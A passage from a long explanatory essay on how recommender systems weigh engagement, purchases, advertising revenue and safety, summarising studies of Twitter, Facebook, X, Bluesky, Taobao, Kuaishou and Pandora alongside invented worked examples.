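|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Click on a link in the tweet | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Reply | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The model can also account for combinations of behaviours. Long activity in the app gave a 0.91 chance of value when it followed opening a notification from the phone's home screen, but 0.64 when it followed a click inside the app, presumably because that person was already using Twitter. A score with one fixed weight per behaviour cannot make this distinction.

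The method needs further assumptions. To estimate how often people click on things they don't value, Milli and colleagues used notifications that Twitter had sent at random and assumed that nobody valued any of them, which is hard to believe. They also set the share of valued notifications at half. Because of these assumptions, the estimates are better read as a ranking of behaviours than as real percentages. The evidence for the ranking is also thin. Milli and colleagues did not compare their estimates with survey answers, and they deliberately reported no engagement results because engagement can't validate a measure meant to differ from it. They checked whether the ranking looked reasonable, after already revising the model once because it did not.

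The choice of anchor also determines what "value" means. The viewer of the famine report might well press "See less often" because one such report a week is enough for them. The model would then treat the report as having no value to them, even though they were glad to have seen it.

### What Twitter's ranking chose and what its users wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of how far engagement departs from stated preference, an audit carried out without Twitter's help. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. The extension covered the page while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had chosen for each person. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the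 ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They used this chronological timeline as the baseline, so differences between the two timelines cannot come simply from whom people followed.

Participants then saw both sets of tweets mixed in random order. They reported which emotions each tweet expressed and which it made them feel, and answered questions about its politics if it was political. They also answered "yes", "no" or "indifferent" when asked whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. People could take part up to four times, and the study collected 1,730 usable responses (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, preprint). On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both timelines.

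The table gives the effect of the engagement ranking compared with the chronological timeline, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 | |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 | |
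| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 | |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 | |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

An effect of 0.47 would move an average user's timeline to about the 68th percentile for anger, while an effect of 0.06 would move it only to the 52nd for how much the user wanted the tweets. Yet the ranking made a large difference to how much people used Twitter. According to Cunningham and colleagues, users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological timeline for years saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. Ranking by engagement was only slightly better than a chronological timeline at choosing tweets that users said they wanted, and for political tweets it was worse.

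Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the engagement ranking's choices, which made them happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. The result therefore doesn't show that engagement ranking generally gives people what they hate. The clear conflict between engagement and preference was over political tweets. Non-political tweets were scored as zero for partisanship and hostility, so part of the increase in those figures may come from the ranking choosing more political tweets, not nastier ones.

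### Re-ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third timeline. They gave each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets a score of 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent or −1 for no, and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than the engagement ranking, and it was less partisan and less hostile.

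The new timeline was more pleasant, but partly because people heard less from those who disagreed with them. It was less partisan almost entirely because tweets from the other political side disappeared. It was less hostile because people removed attacks on their own side, while the share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. The new timeline did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

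A small change to the rule avoided much of this. When two tweets had the same score, the researchers put the one without hostility first. The modified timeline cut hostile content much further, without showing people more from their own side. Users had only three possible answers for about twenty tweets, so there must have been many ties for the second criterion to break. But that criterion came from the researchers' own judgement that hostility is bad, not from what users had said they wanted.

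The re-ranking could use only those twenty or so tweets, and Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had already selected about half of them. Twitter could have searched a far larger pool, which may have included civil tweets from the other side that people would have welcomed. The test also gave stated preferences an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers sorted tweets by people's actual answers, whereas a platform would have to rely on predictions that correlate weakly with those answers.

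The audit also covered only one moment on one platform, under the ranking of early 2023, so it can't show whether people would have come back more or less often to the timeline they said they wanted, or how authors would have responded to it. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole. On a related question, Northwestern University (2026) describes a longer experiment, which ran for two months and covered about 20 million posts. It compared an engagement-based feed and a chronological one with a "diversified" feed that gave less prominence to extremely frequent posters and toxic posts, and more to constructive exchanges. The diversified feed reduced exposure to toxic content while maintaining people's enjoyment of the platform, although researchers chose what to demote, as with the tie-break.

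### Snap choices and considered ones

In the two-selves model, people watch more than they want because an impulsive self makes some of the choices. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argue in *Automating Automaticity* that people's behaviour differs more from their preferences when they act quickly. People tend to favour others like themselves more in snap decisions than in careful ones, so an algorithm that learns from snap decisions should pick up a bias that its users don't endorse.

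In the first experiment, 981 people chose films recommended by strangers whose names suggested a race and a gender. Participants who felt rushed were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for those who had plenty of time. An algorithm trained on the rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than others, while one trained on the unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher. A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no significant favouritism in either condition, although the algorithms trained on its data still showed some.

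Agan and colleagues then audited Facebook over video calls. They asked 662 American users to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they wanted to see the posts from people near the top of their News Feed. Among posts that people wanted equally, Facebook ranked those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. In India, where they defined groups by religion, the difference was 1.11 places. They found no such bias in People You May Know, the feature that suggests new friends, and users said they deliberated more when choosing friends than when scrolling through posts. But the two features differ in many other ways, and for suggested friends the researchers asked how familiar the person was, not how much the user wanted the suggestion.

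For 104 of the American users, they also recorded recent behaviour. Friends of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts that users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that Facebook showed, and 59.9% of the last ten that users had reacted to or commented on. On these figures, ranking by stated preference would have given people more posts from outside their own group, whereas on Twitter it gave them fewer.

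Milli and colleagues suggest that racial favouritism is more of a reflex, while political loyalty may be a considered preference, so people may still not want the other party's tweets after thinking about it. Another explanation is that people will tell a researcher that they dislike their political opponents but won't admit to preferring friends of their own race. Agan and colleagues reasonably reply that none of the 50 participants they asked had guessed that the study was about race. But people may be careful about how they rate a friend's post while a stranger watches the screen, even if they don't know the study's purpose. The studies also differ in platform and in whether people judged friends or public accounts, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

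Replies are a reason to doubt that automatic behaviour is the whole problem, and that platforms could fix much of it by giving more weight to deliberate actions. Writing a reply takes more thought than lingering on a post, and in the notification model a reply was strong evidence of value. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found something different in a study of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. They compared the values that people said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts.

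Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among these posts, the ones that X's ranking promoted ran slightly against people's values, at −0.15. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but their replies showed little correlation with their values (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats). Replies were 6.8% of the engagement the researchers recorded, but Twitter's published code had weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which people argue with posts they object to and the ranking then shows them more such posts. They have not tested this causally, and their data on personal engagement come from 149 people.

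The two findings about replies may both be right. Someone who writes a furious answer to a post is unlikely to press "See less often" on it first, so a model anchored on that button would treat the argument as valuable. Only the person who wrote the reply could say whether it was worth their time, and they probably couldn't tell until the next day.

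## Purchases, sign-ups and advertising revenue

Buying something takes more commitment than replying to a post or letting a video play, and it also pays the platform directly. To rank by purchases or other conversions, a recommender has to estimate what the company will earn, on average, from showing an item once:

expected value = P(click) × P(purchase, given a click) × margin

The margin is what the company keeps from a sale. For a marketplace, this is usually a commission. Leaving out any of the three terms can change the ranking, as in this invented example.

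| Per 1,000 showings | Phone case | Desk lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 60 | 30 |
| Purchases | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Margin per sale | $2 | $8 |
| Earnings | $2.40 | $7.20 |

The phone case gets more clicks and purchases than the lamp, but the lamp earns three times as much. Jannach describes how a hotel site could make the same mistake by recommending discounted rooms, which brings in more bookings but may reduce profit. The margin on a paid sign-up must be forecast, since it depends on how long the new member stays.

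### Why purchases are hard to predict

*Entire Space Multi-Task Model* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) reports 8.95 billion showings, 324 million clicks and 1.77 million purchases for recommendations on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. People clicked on 3.6% of what they saw and bought after 0.55% of those clicks, or about one purchase per 5,000 showings.

Models that estimate the chance of a purchase after a click were usually trained on impressions that users had clicked. They then had to score every candidate, including products that similar shoppers had rarely clicked. For example, the few people who click on a cello are mostly cellists, so the model has almost no data for scoring cellos for anyone else.

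Ma and colleagues' model, ESMM, learns from the whole sequence of showing, click and purchase. One network estimates P(click), another estimates P(purchase, given a click), and the model multiplies the two to estimate the chance that a showing leads to both. Training compares only the click estimate and this joint estimate with what happened, because those outcomes are known for every showing. The estimate of purchases after a click improves indirectly, through its effect on the joint estimate. Estimating the joint and click rates separately and dividing the first by the second would give the same quantity in theory, but click rates are so small that slight errors in them can change the result greatly, sometimes pushing it above 1. The two networks also share their descriptions of users and products, so the purchase network benefits from click data, which is far more plentiful than purchase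 data.

Among people who had clicked in a public sample of the Taobao data, ESMM ranked a random buyer above a random non-buyer 68.6% of the time, compared with 66.0% for the conventional model. A version without the shared descriptions reached 68.3%, so most of the gain came from training on the whole chain. The design may matter less than the extra data. O'Brien and Liu (2021), in *An Analysis Of Entire Space Multi-Task Models For Post-Click Conversion Prediction*, tried several designs on app-install ads at Twitter and found that the designs gained about equally from click data.

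ESMM does not account for the delay between a click and a purchase. Someone may click on a sofa today and buy it ten days later. If the model trains on fresh data, that click is counted as a non-purchase, but if training waits until every purchase has had time to happen, the model learns outdated preferences. Counting purchases as soon as they arrive, and non-purchases only when the waiting period ends, makes the model predict too many sales, because the data include recent buyers but not recent non-buyers.

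Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *MTL-MHOL*, divided the waiting period into four windows and gave the model a separate output for each. Each output estimates the chance *h* that someone who has not yet bought will buy in that window, and it can learn from a click as soon as the window closes. The chance of a purchase at any time is then

P(purchase) = 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)(1 − *h*₃)(1 − *h*₄)

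With chances of 3%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%, for example, the combined chance is 4.9%. Tejera Vicente and colleagues tested this on data from the advertising company Criteo, in which 4.9% of showings led to a conversion within 12 days. An ESMM-style model's average prediction was about 3.3 percentage points too high, while the new model's was off by about 0.3 points. Most of the improvement came from getting the overall level right. A plain network did almost as well when they shifted its predictions to the correct average. This kind of error hardly changes how products rank against each other, because it inflates all their scores by a similar proportion, but it matters when a platform compares purchases with something else.

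Purchases are also hard to trace to a recommendation, because shoppers often click on one product and buy another. *Click A, Buy B* (2025) reports that this accounts for a significant number of conversions on one advertising platform. A model that credits these purchases to the last product clicked will overvalue popular products that attract clicks, while one that ignores them may stop showing products that help people compare. The proposed remedy is to predict purchases of the clicked product and of other products as separate tasks.

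### Minutes against money

Suppose a short-video app has one slot to fill. A ten-minute video earns $0.004 a minute from advertising, or $0.04 per viewer. A one-minute shopping clip leads 2% of viewers to buy something, and the app earns a $3 commission on each purchase, so the clip brings in an average of $0.06 per viewer. Ranking by revenue would put the clip in the slot, even though the video would produce more watch time.

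The clip earns more than the video only if at least 1.33% of viewers buy. If the true rate were 1.2%, the clip would bring in $0.036 and the app should show the video. But a model that overestimated sales by two thirds, as the ESMM-style model did on Criteo's data, would estimate the rate at 2%, and the app would show the clip. The choice also depends on what viewers do next, because the clip is nine minutes shorter than the video. If they spend those minutes on other videos with the same advertising, the app earns another $0.036, but if they buy and close the app, it earns nothing more.

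Although these forecasts are uncertain, the company can compare minutes and purchases by converting both into dollars, but it has no such common unit for satisfaction and safety.

*STCRank* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measured the conflict in the shopping section of Kuaishou. When a shopper taps a product there, the app opens a full-screen series of similar products that the shopper swipes through. When the engineers began ranking products higher if they were likely to keep people swiping, views of product pages rose by 0.51% but purchases fell by 3.22%. People who bought something left the series immediately 61.3% of the time, compared with 19.7% for everyone else. Because buyers often stopped swiping, the model learned to rank the products they bought lower.

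The engineers then stopped counting an exit after a purchase as a failure, and trained the swiping prediction only on the first product in each series. With both changes, rewarding swipes raised views by 3.60% and purchases by 0.42%. A badly chosen training label had therefore caused much of the conflict, but some of it was real. The ranking also rewarded products that people were expected to view for longer than a set time, originally 25 seconds. Lowering this to five seconds increased views by 4.87% and purchases by 1.90%. Compared with the original setting, two seconds increased views by 8.99% but reduced purchases by 0.49%. The company therefore had no reason to stay at 25 seconds, but it had to choose between more purchases at five seconds and more views at two.

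In *Heterogeneous Multi-treatment Uplift Modeling for Trade-off Optimization in Short-Video Recommendation*, Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested two extra scores in the re-ranking stage of Kuaishou's short-video service, one favouring watch time and the other commercial value. The commercial metric was the number of videos viewed, presumably because more videos leave more room for advertising.

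| Version | Time in the app | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Watch-time score for everyone | +0.125% | −0.227% |
| Commercial score for everyone | −0.094% | +0.151% |
| Both scores for everyone | −0.044% | +0.091% |
| Scores chosen for each user and request | +0.073% | +0.002% |

In the last version, a model estimated how each user would respond to each score and applied the score only where the combined effect looked good. The platform kept more than half of the gain in time without losing views. Zhai and colleagues say that this resolves the trade-off. That seems overstated, since the platform still gave up some of the gain in time and gained almost nothing commercially.

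Other recent tests found no conflict. *LiveForesighter* (2025) describes a model that predicts what a live stream on Kuaishou is about to offer. It raised the value of goods sold by 0.6% to 0.9%, and more people watched for a long time. *UGR* (2026) reports that, over more than 14 days, a new ranking model for Taobao's home page increased clicks and raised the value of goods sold by 2.10%. One advertising measure fell by 0.93%, which was within the company's guardrails. *VCG* (2026) reports a four-week test of a better-matched video feed in a shopping app. The number of videos watched at least halfway rose by about 50%, while revenue and retention remained stable. The confidence interval for that 50% runs from 22% to 78%, so the test was probably too small to detect a modest loss of revenue.

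In these three cases, the engineers made the system better at matching people with items, as YouTube's engineers did with their multitask model. Changing what the ranking rewards has less predictable effects. In Kuaishou's shopping section, several such changes raised both views and purchases, but others raised views and lowered purchases.

### What a sale leaves out

A purchase shows that someone wanted a product enough to pay for it based on a picture and a description. They may change their mind when it arrives, but a recommender trained on orders still counts a returned jacket as a success.

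Returns at least show up in the accounts, so a shop can include them. Suppose two jackets sell equally often. One has a margin of $20, but 40% of buyers return it at a cost to the shop of $10 each, so it earns 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = $8 per order. The other has a margin of $12 and a 5% return rate, so it earns 0.95 × 12 − 0.05 × 10 = $10.90. Ranking by orders and margin alone favors the first jacket, even though the second earns the shop more. Accounting for returns makes the delay problem worse, because the shop doesn't know what an order earned until the return period ends. It also misses customers who regret a purchase but keep it because it was cheap or a nuisance to send back, and only a survey would find them.

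Public experiments offer little evidence of how often this happens. In the Digitec Galaxus test, where training on orders raised sales far more than training on clicks, Weiss and colleagues measured the value of what people ordered, not what they kept. They also checked whether a model trained on orders would mostly show people products they already knew about. The order-trained model relied heavily on whether the shopper had seen an item before, while the click-trained model relied more on ratings and traffic. Yet the share of clicks on products the shopper had not seen in the past 14 days was similar for every version.

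Paid placement departs more deliberately from what suits the shopper. Suppose the best match for a search sells to 3% of the people who see it and earns the platform a $3 commission per sale, or $0.09 per showing. A rival product sells to only 2%, which earns $0.06 in commission, but 10% of people click on it and its seller pays $0.50 per click, which adds $0.05 for a total of $0.11. A platform that ranks by revenue will put the rival on top, and a third fewer shoppers will find something they want to buy.

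According to *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024), Moshary (2024) found that sponsored search listings took business from other listings and reduced the total number of transactions. The platform still gained, because the advertising fees more than made up for the lost commissions.

Paid results can also be useful. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) summarises an experiment by Sahni and Zhang (2024) in which people who saw a search engine's normal number of ads were more satisfied than people who saw 17% fewer. A new shop with few past sales may be able to reach the top of the results only by paying. Whether a paid placement harms the shopper depends on how much worse the advertised product is than the best match, and a platform can limit that gap by refusing ads for products that fall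 too far below it.

### How many ads to show

A platform's advertising revenue is its revenue per hour of use multiplied by the hours people spend there. Showing more ads raises revenue per hour but eventually reduces the hours. If extra ads raise revenue from $1.00 to $1.10 an hour but use later falls from 100 hours to 88, total revenue falls from $100 to $96.80. The company can easily miss this loss if its A/B test ends too soon. If use has fallen only to 96 hours by then, measured revenue will be $105.60, and the company will launch a change that loses money.

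Pandora, an American internet radio service, ran an unusually long experiment on audio ads in its mobile app between June 2014 and April 2016. Goli, Huang and their co-authors first circulated the results in 2018. Pandora assigned nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, a different combination of three, four or six interruptions per hour and an average of one, one and a half or two ads per interruption. A control group of 10% kept the existing pattern. Almost 35 million people took part, and everyone stayed in the same group for 21 months. Pandora could not always find a suitable ad to play, so the groups actually heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads per hour.

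By the final month, each additional ad per hour had reduced listening by 2.08%. The relationship was roughly linear across all nine groups, and splitting the same number of ads into more or fewer breaks made little difference. About 42% of the decline came from people using Pandora on fewer days, 40% from people who stopped listening, and 18% from shorter listening on the days people used it. The effect kept growing for 12 to 15 months, so a test lasting a month or two would have underestimated it by a factor of three, the same error as in the example above.

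The extra ads also pushed some people to pay for the version without them, which cost $4.99 a month. Each additional ad per hour raised the share of subscribers by about 0.14 percentage points and lowered the share of people still listening by about 0.34, so Pandora lost more than two listeners for every subscriber it gained. In a later experiment with more than seven million users over 18 months, subscriptions settled within six months of a change, while listening took more than a year (*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*). A six-month test would measure nearly all of the gain in subscribers but only part of the loss in listening.

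Goli and colleagues' agreement with Pandora prevented them from publishing a revenue analysis, but their figures allow a rough estimate. One more ad per hour was a 27.6% increase. If every ad had sold for the same price, advertising revenue would have risen by about 25%, even after the long-run loss of listening (1.276 × 0.979 = 1.25). The price per ad would have had to fall by about a fifth to cancel this gain. Extra slots were probably worth less, since Pandora filled a smaller share of slots in the groups with the most ads. Still, listeners were much more tolerant than the hypothetical ones who gave up 12% of their hours. The experiment is strong evidence that short tests understate how much advertising reduces listening, but much weaker evidence that platforms show too many ads.

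The kind of ad matters as well as the number. According to *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads*, traffic on Yahoo's front page from people who had seen intrusive ads fell by as much as 6% and stayed lower for over sixty days.

People can also keep using a service but stop noticing its ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain how Google measured this on its search pages. A simple comparison of two groups mixes up what people have learned with the direct effect of seeing a different page. Google therefore showed one group a changed selection of ads, usually for about three months, and then gave both groups the same page again. Any remaining difference in how readily they clicked on ads had to come from learning. To follow the learning as it happened, Google also showed the changed page each day to a newly drawn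 set of people who normally saw the standard one. These people and the long-term group saw the same page that day, so comparing them isolated the effect of past experience.

After each of ten such changes, people's likelihood of clicking on ads gradually rose or fell to a new level. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes the direction to the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked, meaning how relevant the ads were and how good the pages they linked to were. A run of poor ads lowers the value of every later ad. If a site shows 10% more ads and people become 10% less likely to click on each, it gets 1% fewer clicks overall (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99).

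Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for this long-term effect, and later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both the business and users. Their finding concerns ads that earn money when people click, whereas Pandora's advertisers paid for airtime, so a listener who learned to ignore the ads would not have reduced Pandora's revenue as directly.

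The longest experiment suggests that the drop in time spent can overstate how much ads harm users. Since 2013, Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users almost entirely free of ads. In 2022, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta during the research, surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, some with ads and some without. They offered each person money to give up Facebook for a month, and a few of the offers were real. People with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, but the median sum they wanted for giving it up was $31.04, compared with $31.95 for people without ads.

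That difference of about 3% is not statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that ads do little harm to users on balance. But the confidence interval includes a loss of up to $3.06 a month. The experiment therefore cannot quite rule out that the value people got from Facebook fell by 9.4%, the same percentage as their time on it, which would be a loss of about $3.00 a month.

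## Safety, and why harmful material can attract attention

Watch time, purchases and survey answers all come from the person using the platform. Harm can fall on someone else, or on a user who doesn't notice it, so a platform that wants to limit harm needs a separate safety objective, a measure of harm that the ranking system is built to keep low. Harm here means damage to anyone's health, security, money, reputation or rights.

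In principle, a platform would estimate the expected harm of showing an item by multiplying the probability of each kind of harm by its severity and adding the results. But it can rarely observe the harm itself, so it relies on proxies, such as the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts, the number of people who report an item, or a model's estimate of whether trained reviewers would call the item harmful.

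Satisfaction can't serve as the proxy, as three invented cases show.

Suppose a woman recovering from an eating disorder watches weight-loss videos for an hour every evening. She gives them five stars and still says the next day that they were worth her time, but the repetition is making her ill again. The same videos might help a man whose doctor has told him to lose weight, so the harm depends on the viewer as well as the video.

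Suppose a post falsely accuses a named teacher of hurting a pupil. Readers find it gripping, and parents are grateful for the warning. The teacher loses his job, but the platform's surveys don't measure the harm to him because he has no account and can't answer them.

Suppose a mother makes a video describing how her son died of carbon monoxide poisoning and showing how to test an alarm. Many viewers are upset, give the video one star and press "not interested", but some test their alarms. A platform that treated distress or low ratings as evidence of harm would demote a video that may save lives.

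A safety objective would override the viewers' preferences in all three cases. This is easiest to justify in the teacher's case, because the readers' enjoyment comes at his expense. It is harder to justify for the weight-loss videos, because the platform would be claiming to know better than an adult what is good for her.

### Harm from one item and harm from accumulation

The post about the teacher does harm as soon as someone believes it, and a platform can deal with it by reviewing that post on its own. The harm in the first case comes from many weight-loss videos together, so reviewers who judge them one at a time could reasonably approve them all.

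Suppose that reviewers score videos from 0 to 100 for harm, and the platform removes everything above 50. A video of someone describing a lonely evening might score 2, so a viewer could see 400 such videos in a week without the platform removing any. Adding up the scores would reveal the heavy exposure, but may still understate the harm if repetition makes each further video worse. Suppose the harm to a person grows with the square of the number they see. If 100 people see four of the videos each, the total harm is 100 × 4² = 1,600. If one person sees all 400, it is 400² = 160,000, although the total number of views is the same. Nobody has measured how harm actually grows with exposure, but if each further video does even slightly more harm than the last, an average over all users can hide harm concentrated in a few of them.

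A recommender can produce this kind of exposure while working as its designers intended. When someone who is sad lingers on a sad video, the model predicts that they will watch similar videos to the end and recommends more of them. To prevent this, the system must track what each person has recently seen and lower the score of the next similar video. The company must also decide which subjects to count, and a category as broad as "sadness" would include many ordinary love songs.

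TikTok announced in December 2021 that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos that could be harmful when viewed repeatedly. It later turned out that TikTok had withheld the change from millions of users, which is why Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal brought up the announcement in a letter to the company (U.S. Senate, 2026).

### Content close to the limit

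In November 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay on how the company moderated content. He wrote that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to what the platform forbids, wherever the platform draws the line, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like the post. He said this pattern held for almost every kind of content, including revealing photographs and offensive posts that fell short of hate speech.

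If Zuckerberg was right, stricter rules would not remove the problem, because the most engaging posts would then be those just inside the new line. Facebook responded by showing a post to fewer people the closer it came to the line. Suppose an ordinary post gets 10 reactions per 1,000 showings and one near the line gets 14. If the ranking multiplies the 14 by 0.6, the post near the line scores 8.4 and ranks below the ordinary one. Zuckerberg hoped this would also stop people from making such posts to reach a larger audience.

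In January 2019, YouTube began to recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting fake cures for serious illnesses or claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube estimated that these "borderline" videos made up less than 1% of what was on the site. Human evaluators rated a sample of videos, and YouTube trained models on the ratings to find other borderline videos. People could still reach the videos through searches and subscriptions. By the end of that year, according to YouTube, Americans were spending 70% less time on borderline videos that it had recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to.

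YouTube disputes that such videos are especially engaging. In describing its recommendation system, the company said that flat-Earth videos get few views on average, and that demoting tabloid-style videos had raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. Both companies had reasons to favour their own version, because Zuckerberg attributed the problem to human nature and YouTube's account made its business model look harmless. Neither published data that would let outsiders check its claims. Both could be right, since an offensive post may draw many angry comments on Facebook while an offensive video may make people close YouTube.

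### Hiding toxic posts

Outside researchers can test the link between hostility and engagement by changing what people see in their browsers. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) did this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* with 742 people, most of them recruited through Twitter ads. The participants installed an extension that recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for two weeks. For the next six weeks, it also hid toxic posts, comments and replies from a randomly chosen group, without telling them. The extension hid anything that a model predicted at least three in ten people would call toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

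The extension hid 7% of the text items in the treated group's browsers, which lowered the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%.

| Outcome | Effect of hiding toxic text |
|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | −9.2% (1.3 minutes a day) |
| Ads seen on Facebook | −27% |
| Ads seen on Twitter | −6% |
| Time on 38 related sites where nothing was hidden | +22% (1.8 minutes a day) |
| Toxicity of what participants wrote on Facebook | −30% |
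| Toxicity of what participants wrote on Twitter | −25% |

An index of nine kinds of engagement across all three platforms fell by only 0.054 standard deviations, but the loss of advertising on Facebook would concern a company. Participants spent no less time online overall, because they made up the lost minutes on other sites, mostly social media such as Reddit. A platform that reduces harmful material in its feed may therefore lose users to competitors, and might lose less if its competitors did the same.

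Part of the drop could be because hiding 7% of a feed leaves people less to read, and this experiment had no group from which the extension hid the same amount of harmless text. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues point to other research in which changing Facebook's feed did not reduce the time people spent there, and they ran a second experiment that avoids the problem. They showed 4,120 people sets of posts that differed in toxicity. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, a relative increase of 18%. They earned nothing extra for doing so, so curiosity seems to be part of the attraction.

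The researchers also asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts again. People seemed to want more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, though the evidence was only suggestive. Swearing made no significant difference to the amount, and people found the profane post more entertaining than its milder version. A filter that removes "toxicity" therefore treats a rude joke much like an attack on a minority, even though readers may be glad to see the joke.

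### Does a calmer feed have to be less engaging?

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues found no such loss on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), the final version of which appeared in *Science* in 2025. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users installed an extension that could reorder X's "For You" feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and the extension treated posts with at least four as hostile. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving these posts down for one group and inserting more of them for another. Each group had its own controls.

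The main outcome was how warmly people felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Warmth rose by 2.1 degrees (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06) when people saw less of the hostile content and fell by 2.5 (0.17 to 4.79) when they saw more. Anger reported in the feed changed by about 5 points on another 100-point scale and sadness by about 4, but these changes had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. Piccardi and colleagues equate the shift in warmth with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan animosity, though nobody knows whether it would last beyond the week.

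The study found no significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reposts, but it was too small to rule out a sizeable effect on reposting. People who saw more hostility reposted 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in their control group, and even this difference was not significant. The study is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a feed can be made less hostile without reducing engagement. However, one exploratory result does count against Zuckerberg's claim. Political posts got more engagement than others, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

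The Bluesky experiment that Northwestern University describes, in which a "diversified" feed maintained people's enjoyment, also shows how much ranking can increase hostility. In the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so the researchers knew how each one ranked posts. Compared with a chronological feed, ranking by engagement raised moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that political posts alone rose by 57.3% after the election.

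Hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic posts at all, and the engagement-based feed didn't significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. The ranking learned from a small, very active minority but determined what everyone saw. People on that feed also thought the users around them disliked the other party more than they really did. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports a similar effect in four simulated-feed studies with 7,295 participants. People who saw too many moralised and emotional posts overestimated how normal it was to write them, which made them more inclined to write some themselves.

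After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based one. Brady suggests that the trade-off between less divisive content and keeping users may therefore be overstated. The result undermines the idea that people need outrage to enjoy a feed, but greater enjoyment may not increase watch time or advertising revenue. The result also may not hold on other platforms, because Bluesky's users lean left and had chosen a platform without a single compulsory algorithm. It is unclear which part of the design helped, because descriptions of it differ. Northwestern University describes a feed that ranked toxic posts lower, whereas Kellogg Insight reports that it only reduced the prominence of the most over-amplified accounts, without judging content.

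### Less toxic is not always safer

The studies so far use toxicity as a proxy for harm. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) measured harm to users more directly. They followed 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks, hid toxic posts from some of them, and asked everyone standard clinical questions about anxiety and depression. Hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations and raised the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by 12 percentage points.

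This time, the extension also hid an equal share of posts at random for a comparison group, whose mental health did not change. Seeing fewer posts therefore does not explain the harm by itself. The most likely explanation is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. The effect was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and almost absent among those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics more than friendships. A friend's furious post about an election is toxic by the model's definition, but people can also learn from it what their friend cares about.

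The sample is small for such an important claim, and it covers only adults on desktop computers. The finding is about rude text, so it doesn't suggest that anyone benefits from a stream of videos about self-harm. It also doesn't account for harm to third parties. The researchers cite evidence that reducing online hate speech can reduce hate crimes, so a platform might still hide a post that its readers are happier, on balance, to see. They suggest labelling toxic posts and letting people decide whether to open them, or treating posts from friends more leniently than those from influencers.

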